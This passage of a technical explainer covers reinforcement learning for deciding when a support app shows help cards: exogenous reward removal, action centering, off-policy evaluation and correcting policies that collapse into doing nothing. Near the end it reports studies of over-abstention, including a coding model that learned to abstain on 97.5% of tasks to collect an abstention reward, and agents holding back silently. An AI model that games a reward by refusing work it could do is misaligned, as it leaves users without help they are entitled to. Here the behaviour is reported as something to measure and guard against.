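R = R_ext(w) + R_con(s, w, a)

Dietterich and colleagues prove that the total future reward then splits the same way, and that any policy best for the controllable reward is also best for the full reward. The proof works backwards from the last step. With one step left, the external reward is the same whatever the policy does, so it cannot affect which action is best. With two steps left, the policy cannot influence the external reward now or at the next step, and the same argument applies to every earlier step.

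The controllable reward can still depend on w. A driver cannot control the rain but should slow down when it falls. The policy must therefore still observe the external variables, even though the reward they produce is removed.

### When removal makes learning harder

Removing the external reward does not always reduce the noise. The variance of the total reward is

Var(external) + Var(controllable) + 2·Cov(external, controllable)

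where the covariance is negative if one part tends to be high when the other is low. The two parts then partly cancel, and removing one exposes the full variation of the other. Suppose each has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −3. The total has a variance of only 2, so removing the external part doubles the noise.

Dietterich and colleagues measure the benefit by the number of trial runs needed to estimate how good a policy is. Their upper bound on that number is proportional to the variance, so removal lowers it exactly when

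Var(external) > −2·Cov(external, controllable)

The help card comes fairly close to violating this condition, because customers with modem errors stay less often but benefit more from a card. If the app shows cards to exactly those customers, the baseline has a variance of 0.0144, and −2 times the covariance is 0.0096. Removing the baseline therefore helps, but less than it would if the card's benefit were unrelated to the baseline. If the card raised the share of these customers who stay by more than 15 points, which is half the gap between the two baselines, removing the baseline would make the estimate noisier.

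### Finding the external variables

Engineers may not know which variables are external, particularly if each recorded measurement mixes several causes. Dietterich and colleagues search for external variables in a log of situations, actions and the situations that followed. They look for weighted sums of the measurements whose next values depend only on their own current values, not on the action. They test for dependence with a form of partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related after accounting for a third, and accept a candidate if the result is below 0.05.

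The *global* algorithm first tests whether the whole situation could be external, then tries smaller and smaller sets of weighted sums until one passes. Each size can require a difficult optimisation. The faster *stepwise* algorithm finds one weighted sum at a time. It searches for sums that do not depend on the action, then checks that each one is independent of the controllable part.

A linear regression then predicts the reward from the external variables, and the learner trains on the difference between the actual reward and the prediction. If the variables really are external, a poor regression does not change which policy is best, but it may remove little noise or even add some.

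The researchers tested both algorithms with *Q-learning*, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action. For the phone network, they built a simulator from five days of hourly data on 105 cells. The action set the signal strength at which users could switch to another frequency band. Learning levelled off after 165 steps with the external reward removed. Ordinary Q-learning had achieved 73% of that improvement by then and needed another 90 steps to catch up.

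The researchers designed another task to violate the covariance condition. Its external reward had a variance of 0.235, below the 0.388 needed for removal to help. A learner given the intended split learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning, as the theory predicts. But the two search algorithms matched ordinary Q-learning, because they found external variation that the researchers had unknowingly put into the task.

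The last task had 15 external and 15 controllable variables, mixed into 30 measurements. Both algorithms clearly beat ordinary Q-learning, and the global one also beat a learner that was given the true split. None of the learners came close to the best possible policy in the time allowed, so the experiment shows only that the two algorithms learn faster early on.

A longer follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (2023), extends the theory and both kinds of search. The algorithms still assume that the external variables are linear combinations of the measurements. The paper also tests them on nonlinear tasks, tasks with discrete states and tasks with many actions, where they sometimes fail.

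### When only the outside world is unknown

A program can sometimes learn about external factors without exploring. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) gives the example of a reservoir. The operator does not know how much water will flow in, but knows exactly how releasing water changes the level. The inflow is the same whatever the operator does, so every day of data helps evaluate every possible release, including ones the operator has never tried.

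They prove a corresponding limit on *regret*, the total reward lost while learning compared with the best policy. For a standard method, the main term of the limit grows with the square root of the product of the numbers of external states, controllable states and actions. For their method, it grows with the square root of the number of external states alone, apart from logarithmic factors. With 50 controllable states and four actions, their main term is about 14 times smaller.

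The support app has the opposite problem, because the unknown is how customers respond to a card. Removing external variation makes each session with a card more informative, but the app still has to show some cards to collect that data.

### Learning only the effect of acting

Subtracting a baseline requires estimating it, which may be difficult if people's behaviour keeps changing. For HeartSteps, the app that suggests walks, the baseline is how much a person walks without a suggestion. It depends on weather, work and much else that the phone does not record. Greenewald and colleagues propose *action centering*, a method that avoids estimating this baseline.

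The app decides at random whether to send a suggestion, with a known probability π. The learner then multiplies the outcome Y by (a − π), where a is 1 if the app sent the suggestion and 0 if not. On average, this gives

E[(a − π)·Y] = π(1 − π)·t(x)

With π at 0.6, the multiplier is +0.4 in 60% of cases and −0.6 in the other 40%, so it averages zero. Anything that stays the same with and without a suggestion therefore cancels on average, even if the baseline changes completely from day to day. Dividing by π(1 − π) gives an unbiased estimate of the action effect.

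The learner can then use a simple model for the effect alone. In the HeartSteps data, Greenewald and colleagues used seven features to describe the baseline but only four for the effect of a suggestion. Their upper bound on regret grows with the square of the number of effect features (16 here), whereas the bound for a standard method grows with the square of the total number of features (121 here). If the baseline changes over time, the standard method may keep losing reward at a constant rate indefinitely.

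Although the baseline cancels on average, it still adds noise because each estimate contains the whole outcome. This probably helps explain why action centering lost more reward than other methods over limited periods in *RoME*'s simulations. A team can combine the two ideas by subtracting a rough baseline from the outcome and then multiplying by (a − π). The estimate remains unbiased even if the rough baseline is wrong, as long as π is correct.

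### Keeping the chance of acting within bounds

Action centering fails if π, the probability of sending a suggestion, reaches 0 or 1, because the multiplier is then always zero. Greenewald and colleagues therefore keep π between a fixed minimum and maximum. Within those limits, the app sets π to its current estimate of the probability that the suggestion would help.

The limits also protect users from too few or too many suggestions. In most situations, a standard learner eventually settles on almost always or almost never sending a suggestion, even though people's routines change and no model predicts them perfectly. The team sets the limits based on knowledge of the field, and the algorithm cannot change them. They apply to whether the app sends anything, since the choice of message matters less to the user.

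In the HeartSteps pilot study, the app sent a message with a constant probability of 0.6 whenever the participant was available. Greenewald and colleagues later used 33,797 decision points from that study to estimate how learning algorithms would have done if they had kept the probability between 0.2 and 0.8. They estimated that, compared with the constant probability, a standard algorithm would have raised step counts by 1.6% and the action-centred one by 3.9%. No participant received suggestions from either algorithm.

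Such limits prevent a complete collapse, but they have a cost. In the support app's 10,000 sessions, the best policy shows cards to the 2,000 customers with modem errors and keeps 200 more customers than showing nothing. With limits, the app must withhold some of those cards and show some unwanted ones. The last column uses the earlier formula for how many sessions a policy-gradient learner needs before signal equals noise, for a 2-point effect and 40% abandonment:

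| Limits on the chance of a card | Extra customers who stay | Sessions needed at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | No upper bound |
| 5% and 95% | 182 | 12,600 |
| 20% and 80% | 128 | 3,750 |

With the HeartSteps limits, the support app would lose over a third of the card's benefit. With limits of 5% and 95%, it would lose only 9% and still collect enough data to detect within a few months whether its policy had become too cautious. Wide limits seem better for an app with many sessions, but a health app that makes five decisions a day for each person may need to learn faster.

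### Difference rewards and uplift modelling

Researchers in other fields arrived at the same comparison with the null action. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, worked on systems in which many programs share one overall score. If each program trains on that score, most of what it receives reflects what the others did. A *difference reward* gives each program the overall score minus the score the system would have had if that program had taken a default action, such as doing nothing:

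D = G(everyone's actions) − G(the same, but with this program's default action)

The subtracted score does not depend on what the program actually did, so any choice that raises the program's own reward raises the shared score by the same amount. The subtraction also cancels much of the variation that the other programs cause.

The support site might have one program that shows help cards, another that answers questions and a third that sends reminders. If 700 of 1,000 customers stay and 690 would have stayed without the cards, the card program gets a difference reward of 10. A simulator can calculate the 690 by rerunning the same sessions without the cards, but a real site has to estimate it from sessions in which it withheld them.

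Marketers use *uplift modelling* to decide whom to contact. An ordinary model predicts who will buy after receiving an offer, but many of those people would have bought anyway. An uplift model predicts how much the offer changes each person's chance of buying, which is the action effect t(x). With the help card, 78% of customers without modem errors stay, compared with 60% of those with errors. A team that showed the card to the customers most likely to stay after seeing it would therefore choose those without errors, who are the wrong group.

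The simplest uplift method trains one model on people who received the offer and another on people who did not, then subtracts the second model's prediction from the first's. Like the reward models discussed earlier, both models can predict the baseline accurately and still get the effect wrong. Another method trains a single model to predict the outcome multiplied by (a − π) and divided by π(1 − π), the same quantity that action centering uses. This target equals the effect on average but is very noisy for any one person, so the method needs a lot of data.

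### Replacing outcomes with predictions

A recommender can also train on the expected response instead of the actual one. The same user may buy a product one day and ignore it the next for reasons the system never sees. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Stabilization for Recommender Systems* (Cai, Bao and colleagues, 2023) trains a reward model to predict the average response to each recommendation, then uses that prediction as the learner's reward. In the help card example, showing a card to a customer with modem errors would earn a reward of 0.6 every time, instead of 1 or 0.

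The experiments used Virtual Taobao, a public simulator of an online shop, with a reward of 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise. The table shows how many simulated sessions each learner needed to reach a set level of purchases. Value-based learners estimate how good each action is, policy-based learners adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and actor-critic learners do both. The advanced versions also train on a task that helps them represent users and products.

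| Type of learner | Basic, actual responses | Basic, predicted | Advanced, actual responses | Advanced, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-based | Never | 3,300 | 2,070 | 1,620 |
| Actor-critic | Never | 2,940 | 3,280 | 1,670 |
| Policy-based | Never | 7,560 | 9,430 | 4,870 |

Predicted rewards roughly halved the time for the advanced actor-critic and policy-based learners. The advanced value-based learner gained less, and Cai and colleagues suggest that such methods already tolerate noise better.

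They also tested the method for two weeks on a live system that recommends coupons, with more than 10 million participants. Users returned 3.16% more often and made 0.89% more payments with coupons than under a system that considered only the immediate response. However, the new system also planned for later rewards, and some or all of the gain may have come from that planning.

Predicting the reward is riskier than subtracting a baseline, because the prediction depends on the action. An error in the baseline b(x) shifts both options equally, but an error in the predicted reward for showing a card can change which option looks better. The simulator avoided the worst of these errors because it drew each purchase at random from a known probability.

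The method also adds little when there is only one decision. A policy trained on predicted rewards for the help card will learn to choose whichever option the reward model scores higher, which Comcast's production model already did directly. The method helped in Virtual Taobao, where the task was longer and a noisy response at one step also disturbs the learner's estimates for earlier steps.

### What subtraction leaves behind

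Subtracting a baseline does not remove confounding. In the earlier log of 1,000 customers, cards appeared to raise abandonment by 14.5 points because the logging policy showed them mostly to customers with a faulty connection. If the log does not record the fault, the team can only subtract the same average from every session, which leaves the gap at 14.5 points.

Action centering can correct this if the app saved the probability of showing a card in each session, even if it did not save the reason. In that log, the probability was 80% for customers with a fault and 5% for the rest. With those probabilities, the method estimates that cards *lower* abandonment by 4.6 points, an average that gives more weight to customers whose probability was closer to 50%. The method depends on accurate probabilities. If the team used the overall share of sessions with a card, 20%, for everyone, it would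 get the misleading 14.5 points again.

The split into external and controllable parts may also be false. The controllable reward can depend on external variables, so the card does not have to help everyone equally. The more serious mistake is to treat something as external when the system influences it. Suppose unwanted cards gradually lead customers to open the app four times a month instead of five, and each visit earns a reward. If the team treats the number of visits as an external measure of demand and subtracts the reward predicted from it, the harm done by the cards disappears from the training data. Dietterich and colleagues' dependence test should catch a strong influence of this kind, but it could miss a slow one if the effect at each step is small.

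A baseline can remove only the variation that the recorded features predict. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that when a learner cannot observe the external variables, learning is in general as hard as in a broad class of problems without exogenous structure. In its experiments, algorithms that could observe these variables consistently lost less reward.

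Recording why people come may therefore help more than improving the algorithm. Suppose the support app's customers are split equally between two kinds of request, and 10% of those with the first kind leave, compared with 70% of those with the second, so that 40% leave overall. Subtracting each group's average rate of leaving from its customers' outcomes reduces the variance from 0.24 to 0.15, so a test that needed 9,600 sessions per arm needs only 6,000. The app has to record the kind of request before it chooses whether to show a card, because a card offering to fix the internet may change what customers ask for.

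## Checking and correcting a trained policy with logged data

A team that suspects a new model of doing too little can evaluate it on logged data before releasing it. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) explains that if the logging policy chose its actions at random with known probabilities, its log can be used to get an unbiased estimate of how any other policy would have performed.

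The standard method, *inverse propensity scoring*, keeps the sessions in which the new policy would have made the recorded choice. It gives more weight to choices that the logging policy rarely made:

estimate = (1/n)·Σ w·Y

Here n is the number of sessions, Y is the outcome, and w is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action, divided by that action's propensity. If the new policy doesn't randomize, w is 1/propensity when it would take the recorded action and 0 otherwise. If the logging policy makes a choice a quarter of the time and the new policy would make the same choice, that session counts four times, because it also represents three similar sessions where the logging policy chose differently.

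Suppose the support app shows the card to a random quarter of its customers, and the log has 1,000 sessions. The team wants to know how many customers would stay if only those with modem errors saw the card. By chance, 60 of the 200 customers with modem errors saw it, rather than the expected 50.

| Customers | New policy's choice | Sessions that match | Weight | Stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with modem errors | Card | 60 | 4 | 36 |
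| 800 without | No card | 600 | 1.33 | 480 |

With the first section's figures, the right answer is 76%. The formula gives (36 × 4 + 480 × 1.33)/1,000, or 78.4%. This is too high because the weights of the matching sessions add up to 1,040, but the formula divides by the 1,000 sessions. If every customer had stayed, the estimate would have been 104%. The *self-normalized* estimate divides by the total weight and gives 784/1,040, or 75.4%.

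The error matters more when a learner searches through many policies for the one with the highest estimate. Suppose leaving the app earns −1 and staying earns 0. A policy whose choices never match the log then gets a plain estimate of 0, the best possible score, although the log has no evidence about it. Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, call this *propensity overfitting*. Adding 1 to every reward should not change which policy is best, but it makes the search favour policies that match the log as often as possible. Self-normalized estimates rise by exactly 1, and they always stay within the range of the actual rewards. Swaminathan and Joachims also note that the weights should average about 1, so an average far from 1 suggests a bad estimate.

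The effective sample size mentioned earlier is

(Σw)²/Σw²

which comes to about 534 in this example. The log has 1,000 sessions, but 340 of them don't match the new policy and the rest have unequal weights.

Jeunen (2026) proves in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that another correction does at least as well as self-normalization when the log is large. This correction subtracts a fixed number from every outcome before weighting and adds it back afterwards. Self-normalization behaves like this method with the policy's own value as the fixed number, which is usually not the best choice. In the example, self-normalization cuts the variance per session from 0.756 to 0.385, and the best fixed number, 0.66, cuts it to 0.376. Jeunen still considers self-normalization a convenient default for very small samples.

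*Learning to Call* (2025) used the plain method in a trial of phone calls for a maternal health programme. The programme had called some women at times chosen at random from seven slots. Without making any extra calls, the researchers used this data to evaluate calling each woman in the slot where she had answered most often so far. They counted each matching call seven times and estimated that women would answer 43.6% of calls, slightly fewer than the 44.8% they answered at random times. The programme had too little data on each woman to find her best slot.

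### Comcast's estimates against live tests

In October 2019, Rome and colleagues ran two models, A and B, on live traffic for two weeks and compared their real click rates with estimates from three earlier logs. One log came from the random policy and another from the production model, which always made the same choice for the same data.

The third came from a *segmented* policy that the team designed as a compromise. They used the chatbot's language system to label each customer's first message as internet trouble, television trouble or something else. They trained three simple models to predict these labels from modem errors, Wi-Fi measurements and television errors. The team then grouped customers by the three yes-or-no predictions and set the probability of each card by hand for every group. This let them show the internet card often to customers who probably had internet trouble, while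 still choosing cards at random.

The table shows how far each estimate was from the real click rate, in relative terms.

| Log | A, plain | A, self-normalized | B, plain | B, self-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −91.1% | −0.9% | −80.1% | +0.3% |
| Segmented | −41.8% | +1.5% | −45.3% | +3.2% |
| Production | −54.6% | +4.2% | −50.3% | +15.0% |

Logs recorded during the live test gave similar results. Self-normalized estimates were off by at most 4.8% with the random policy and by less than 1% with the segmented one. When the team used one live model's log to estimate the other's click rate, the errors were 4.2% and 12.8%.

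Most of the 91% error in model A's plain estimate seems to come from dividing by too large a number, though Rome and colleagues rejected the plain estimates as too variable. They wanted the click rate per card, so they used only sessions with a card. The random policy had shown 65,582 cards, and the effective sample size implies that model A would have shown the same card in 1,996 of those sessions. Each match counts three times because the random policy chose each option a third of the time, so the total weight is 5,988. The plain formula divides by 65,582 rather than 5,988, which makes the result about 9% of what it should be. The same calculation for model B gives about 20%, which matches its 80% error.

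The large errors therefore arose mainly because the two models seldom showed cards. The random policy showed a card in two-thirds of sessions, so the same figures imply that model A would have shown one in about 6% of sessions and model B in about 13%. Noise was a smaller problem. In a separate test, the standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points for the plain estimate and 1.1 for the self-normalized estimate.

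Jeunen's correction would not have worked on these data either, because it assumes that the weights average 1. A team could use it by also keeping the sessions without a card, estimating clicks per session and cards per session separately, and dividing the first by the second.

The production log had the largest errors, even though its effective sample sizes, around 3,700, were well above the segmented log's 1,013 and 1,596. This is likely because the production log can only show what happens when both models choose the same card, and they probably agree most often on the obvious cases, where customers are more likely to click. All four estimates from logs without randomness were too high, which fits this explanation. An estimate can have a large effective sample size and still be biased, because effective sample size only measures how noisy the estimate is.

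Rome and colleagues also tried a version of the production model that chose at random 5% of the time, but this did not solve the problem. Each option that the model did not favour had a propensity of about 1.7%, so a single click on one could get a weight of 60. They capped such weights, which introduces some bias. In a test on another model, estimates from this log were far too high. They suspect this was partly because they had trained that model on the same kind of log.

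In that test, the random log's estimate settled about 10% too low, while the segmented log's was within 5% for larger samples. Possible reasons for the random log's error include business rules that sometimes overrode the recorded choice, and older data. So even a fully random log can give a wrong estimate if its recorded probabilities are wrong. Rome and colleagues recommend first testing a log by using it to estimate the current production model's results, which the team already knows.

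Confidence intervals need a similar check. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) warns that the usual intervals are unreliable when some weights are very large relative to the number of samples.

### Comparing whole policies by abandonment

Abandonment was too noisy to train on, but it differed clearly between Comcast's policies. In the comparison mentioned earlier, each of the roughly 700,000 customers stayed on one policy for the whole two weeks.

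| Policy | Share of traffic | Abandonment relative to production |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5% | +56.2% |
| Segmented | 10% | +31.2% |
| Production with 5% random choices | 25% | +5.2% |
| Production | 60% | (reference) |

If the production policy lost 20% of customers and each customer counted once, the random policy lost about 11 percentage points more. With 35,000 customers on the random policy, the standard error of that difference is about a quarter of a point. Even the smallest difference in the table, about one point, would be nine times its standard error. Averaging over tens of thousands of customers gives strong evidence about a policy, even though a single customer's departure gives almost none.

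It was also an easy comparison, because the random and production policies made different choices in most sessions. Using abandonment to fine-tune a good policy takes much more data than using it to detect a badly wrong one, because two candidate models may differ in only 1% of sessions. If the better choice lowers abandonment by 10 points in those sessions, the overall difference is 0.1 points. With 200,000 customers per model and a 20% abandonment rate, the standard error of that difference is 0.13 points, so the test would probably miss it.

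The comparison also shows that exploration increased abandonment. Weighted by traffic share, the three policies with random choices raised total abandonment by about 7% over what production alone would have had. The version with 5% random choices did worse than expected. Replacing 5% of production's choices with random ones should raise abandonment by about 2.8%, roughly half the observed increase, and Rome and colleagues do not explain the difference.

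The team usually trained new models on the segmented log and tested them on the random one. Each customer stayed with one policy, so with this split no customer appeared in both the training and test sets.

### Adding a constant to the null action

When a trained model showed too few cards, Comcast changed its output instead of retraining it. Rome and colleagues call the procedure *Post-Hoc Reward Distribution Hacking*, and called the number they added the "fudge factor". It has four steps:

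1. Add a constant, γ, to the model's predicted reward for showing no card. A negative γ makes the model show more cards.
2. For many values of γ, use the log to estimate the action rate and the click rate, and plot one against the other.
3. Choose the point on the curve with the best balance for the business.
4. Try small changes to the scores of all three actions around that point, and keep the version with the lowest estimated abandonment.

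The plot resembles a precision-recall curve, which shows what share of a classifier's alarms are correct as it raises more of them. Here, the click rate replaces precision and the action rate replaces recall. The search in the last step can, for example, make the TV card slightly more likely without changing the internet card.

Take a model that scores 10,000 invented sessions and shows almost no cards:

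| Group | Sessions | Predicted lead of "no card" | Would click if shown a card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | −0.05 | 60% |
| 2 | 450 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 35% |
| 4 | 2,500 | 0.35 | 12% |
| 5 | 6,000 | 0.60 | 4% |

Without a correction, the model shows a card only to the first group. Lowering the score for "no card" adds the other groups one at a time:

| γ | Action rate | Click rate, all cards | Click rate, newly added cards |
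|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 60% | |
| −0.15 | 5% | 51% | 50% |
| −0.25 | 15% | 40% | 35% |
| −0.40 | 40% | 23% | 12% |
| −0.65 | 100% | 11% | 4% |

If a card is worth showing when the customer has at least a 20% chance of clicking it, the team should choose −0.25. At −0.40 the overall click rate is still above 20%, but only because the good cards make up for 2,500 bad ones. Comcast's curve shows the overall rate, so a team has to calculate the rate for the added cards from the difference between neighbouring points.

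For a model that predicts rewards, adding γ has nearly the same effect as adding γ to every reward for showing nothing and then retraining. The procedure can therefore revise the break-even probability without retraining. Looking at two measures also shows a trade-off that isn't visible in a single reward. Gauci and colleagues similarly designed Facebook's Horizon system to estimate each recorded metric separately, and it lets engineers change how the metrics combine into a reward without rebuilding the data.

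### The collapsed model after the correction

Comcast's comparison of three training methods included the policy-gradient model that almost stopped showing cards. These are the estimates before any correction:

| Training method | Sessions with a card | Click rate relative to the logging policy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting rewards | 5.43% | +101% | 667 |
| Predicting rewards, weighted | 13.83% | +60% | 555 |
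| Policy gradient | 0.394% | +72% | 14 |

Rome and colleagues write that the policy-gradient model had the highest click rate, but in their table it is second. Its rank hardly matters, because the effective sample size is only 14. If customers clicked 8% of the random policy's cards, a rate 72% higher would be about two clicks in 14 sessions, and one click fewer would put the model below the random policy. UBC's *SNIS Effective Sample Size*, a course page, gives 2/√(effective sample size) as an upper limit on the typical error for outcomes between −1 and 1. For this model the limit is 0.53, so it rules out almost no plausible click rate.

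The first row also looks inconsistent. All three models were evaluated on the same random log, so their effective sample sizes should be roughly proportional to how often they showed cards. For each percentage point of sessions in which it showed cards, the weighted model has about 40 effective sessions and the policy-gradient model about 36, but the first model has 123. One of the first model's figures is probably wrong.

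The correction changed the ranking of the methods. At higher action rates, the shifted policy-gradient model and the shifted reward-prediction model both clearly beat the weighted model, which had shown the most cards before the correction. Without the correction, Comcast would have rejected the policy-gradient model and might have released the weighted one. How often a model acts straight after training is therefore a poor guide to how well it can tell customers apart.

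Rome and colleagues say that the procedure let them release versions that kept improving on abandonment, whereas performance had previously varied widely from one version to the next. It also made several training methods they had avoided usable.

### What a shifted threshold cannot repair

The correction works only if the model already ranks the sessions well. Suppose the invented model had swapped the third and fourth groups, ranking the 2,500 poor prospects above the 1,000 good ones. After the first 500 cards, the team could reach the good prospects only by showing cards to the poor ones too. The two groups together would click 18.6% of the time, below the 20% threshold, so the team would stop at an action rate of 5%, and no value of γ would help the 1,000 good prospects. A model that had learned nothing about customers would give them all the same score, so the correction would switch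 it from showing no cards to showing cards to everyone.

Language models that choose whether to answer illustrate the difference between moving a threshold and improving a ranking. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had a model rate its own trivia answers and released an answer only if its calibrated confidence was high enough. The system answered 20.2% of the questions and got 23.0% of those wrong. They then added a separate selector trained on 8,000 examples of right and wrong answers, and the system answered 30.9% of the questions and got 14.5% of those wrong. Lowering the threshold on the original confidence score would also have produced more answers, but normally with a higher error rate.

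When we pick the best of many noisy points on a curve, its estimate also tends to be too optimistic, which is known as the optimizer's curse. Estimates for low action rates are especially noisy because few logged sessions match. Rome and colleagues found that their curves were jagged when they had too little data or too little randomness, which makes the problem easy to see.

A stricter approach is to compare policies by a lower confidence bound on their value. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) develops such a bound for self-normalized estimates. Pessimism usually favours the null action, but here it would count against a collapsed model, because a click rate based on 14 effective sessions has a very low lower bound. The team should then test the chosen policy on sessions that were not used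 to choose it.

The curve's reliance on clicks is harder to justify, since clicks overstate a card's benefit. The random log also includes customers who saw no card, so a team could compare abandonment with and without a card in each group that a shift would add. This comparison needs more data, but it measures whether the card made a difference. Comcast used abandonment only at the last step, after choosing a region of the curve.

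Despite these faults, the procedure seems a sensible first thing to try on a collapsed model. It needs no retraining, and a bad curve shows that the problem lies in what the model has learned about customers.

### Telling restraint from collapse

A high response rate on few messages doesn't show whether a policy is choosing well or has collapsed. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) tested a learned policy for deciding which Tweets to send as notifications. The policy sent fewer than the existing system, and users opened a much larger share of them. A policy that notified only its keenest users would produce the same pattern. The number of people using the service each day is more useful evidence, and it fell only slightly, and only under some settings.

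#### Action rate by segment

An overall action rate can hide a collapse in one part of the product. Comcast's policy-gradient model never showed the TV card, and a team would miss this if it looked only at the total for both cards. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) similarly argues that average effects are too coarse for judging notifications, because a strategy that engages heavy users may drive away marginal ones. A support app should at least measure action rates separately by channel and by type of fault.

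Each segment's action rate also needs a baseline. One candidate is the share of customers who see no card and then ask for troubleshooting anyway, which Comcast already recorded for its blended reward. If 30% of web customers without a card go on to report a broken connection, and the policy shows cards to 0.5% of web customers, it is probably missing many who need one. If only 1% do, the low action rate looks reasonable. This comparison misses customers who needed help but left without asking.

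#### Random cards for a few customers

A stronger check is to show some cards where the policy would have shown none. Suppose the support app's policy no longer shows anyone a card, and in 5% of sessions the app instead shows one with 50% probability. Detecting the 10-point benefit for customers with modem errors takes about 400 of them with a card and 400 without. A fifth of customers have such errors, so only 1% of all sessions are useful, and the test needs about 80,000 sessions. The early Comcast project would have needed almost three months to collect that many, and the later one less than three days.

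If the random cards help in a segment where the policy shows none, the policy should be showing cards there. If they make no difference or drive customers away, the policy is right to show none. The team has to record the probabilities when the app makes each choice. It should also run the test even when the policy seems to work well, because a policy that has collapsed to showing no cards collects no data on whether they would help.

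#### Comparison with doing nothing

Any policy's score should be reported with the score of a policy that always takes the null action. Chen (2026), in *Speak When You See It*, examined assistants that watch a person cook or repair something through a head-mounted camera and decide when to speak. On one benchmark's measures of speaking time, never speaking matched or beat 11 of the 13 published results. On another benchmark, a timer that raised an alarm 25 seconds into each step, without using the video, scored 0.373 at detecting mistakes, compared with 0.27 for the best published system. Chen recommends reporting how far a system exceeds what such blind rules can achieve. For a help card, a natural second baseline is a policy that shows cards to random customers at the same rate as the trained policy.

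Language models should also be compared with a policy that always refuses. On a second set of questions, the selector trained by Terven and colleagues beat the confidence filter but scored lower than refusing every question. A measure that counts only errors can make a model that almost always abstains look successful. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a coding model that received a reward of 1 for a working program, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 otherwise. It learned to abstain on 97.5% of tasks. Its hallucination rate was 1%, but it solved only 1.5% of the tasks.

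Test designers can also build the comparison into the score. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks on which an agent should act with tasks on which it should hold back, and gives credit only if the agent gets both right, so an agent that never acts scores zero. Holding back without telling the user why normally counts as a failure. When the researchers gave full credit for such silence, the model Kimi K2.5, which held back silently in 37.6% of the relevant runs, gained 24.1 points. For a help card, silence is a legitimate choice and should get full credit, but a policy that was always silent would still score zero because of the pairing.

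*ProACT* (2026) raises the same concern about an assistant for group chats, which might interrupt less simply because it stays silent too often. Letting the assistant decide whether to speak raised the share of its behaviour that a judge considered appropriate from 65.2% to 89.6%. Scoring an assistant that never speaks would help to check whether this concern is justified.

A policy can beat the null action and still have collapsed. Suppose the support app shows a card in 40 of 10,000 sessions, always to customers with modem errors, and keeps four customers who would otherwise have left. In the original example, 2,000 customers have modem errors and the best policy keeps 200 more than showing nothing, so this policy captures 2% of the possible gain. If only 50 customers had modem errors, the best policy would keep five more, and the same 40 cards would capture 80% of the gain. The action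 rate, click rate and advantage over doing nothing are the same in both cases, so the team can distinguish them only by using the random cards shown to customers the policy would have left alone.
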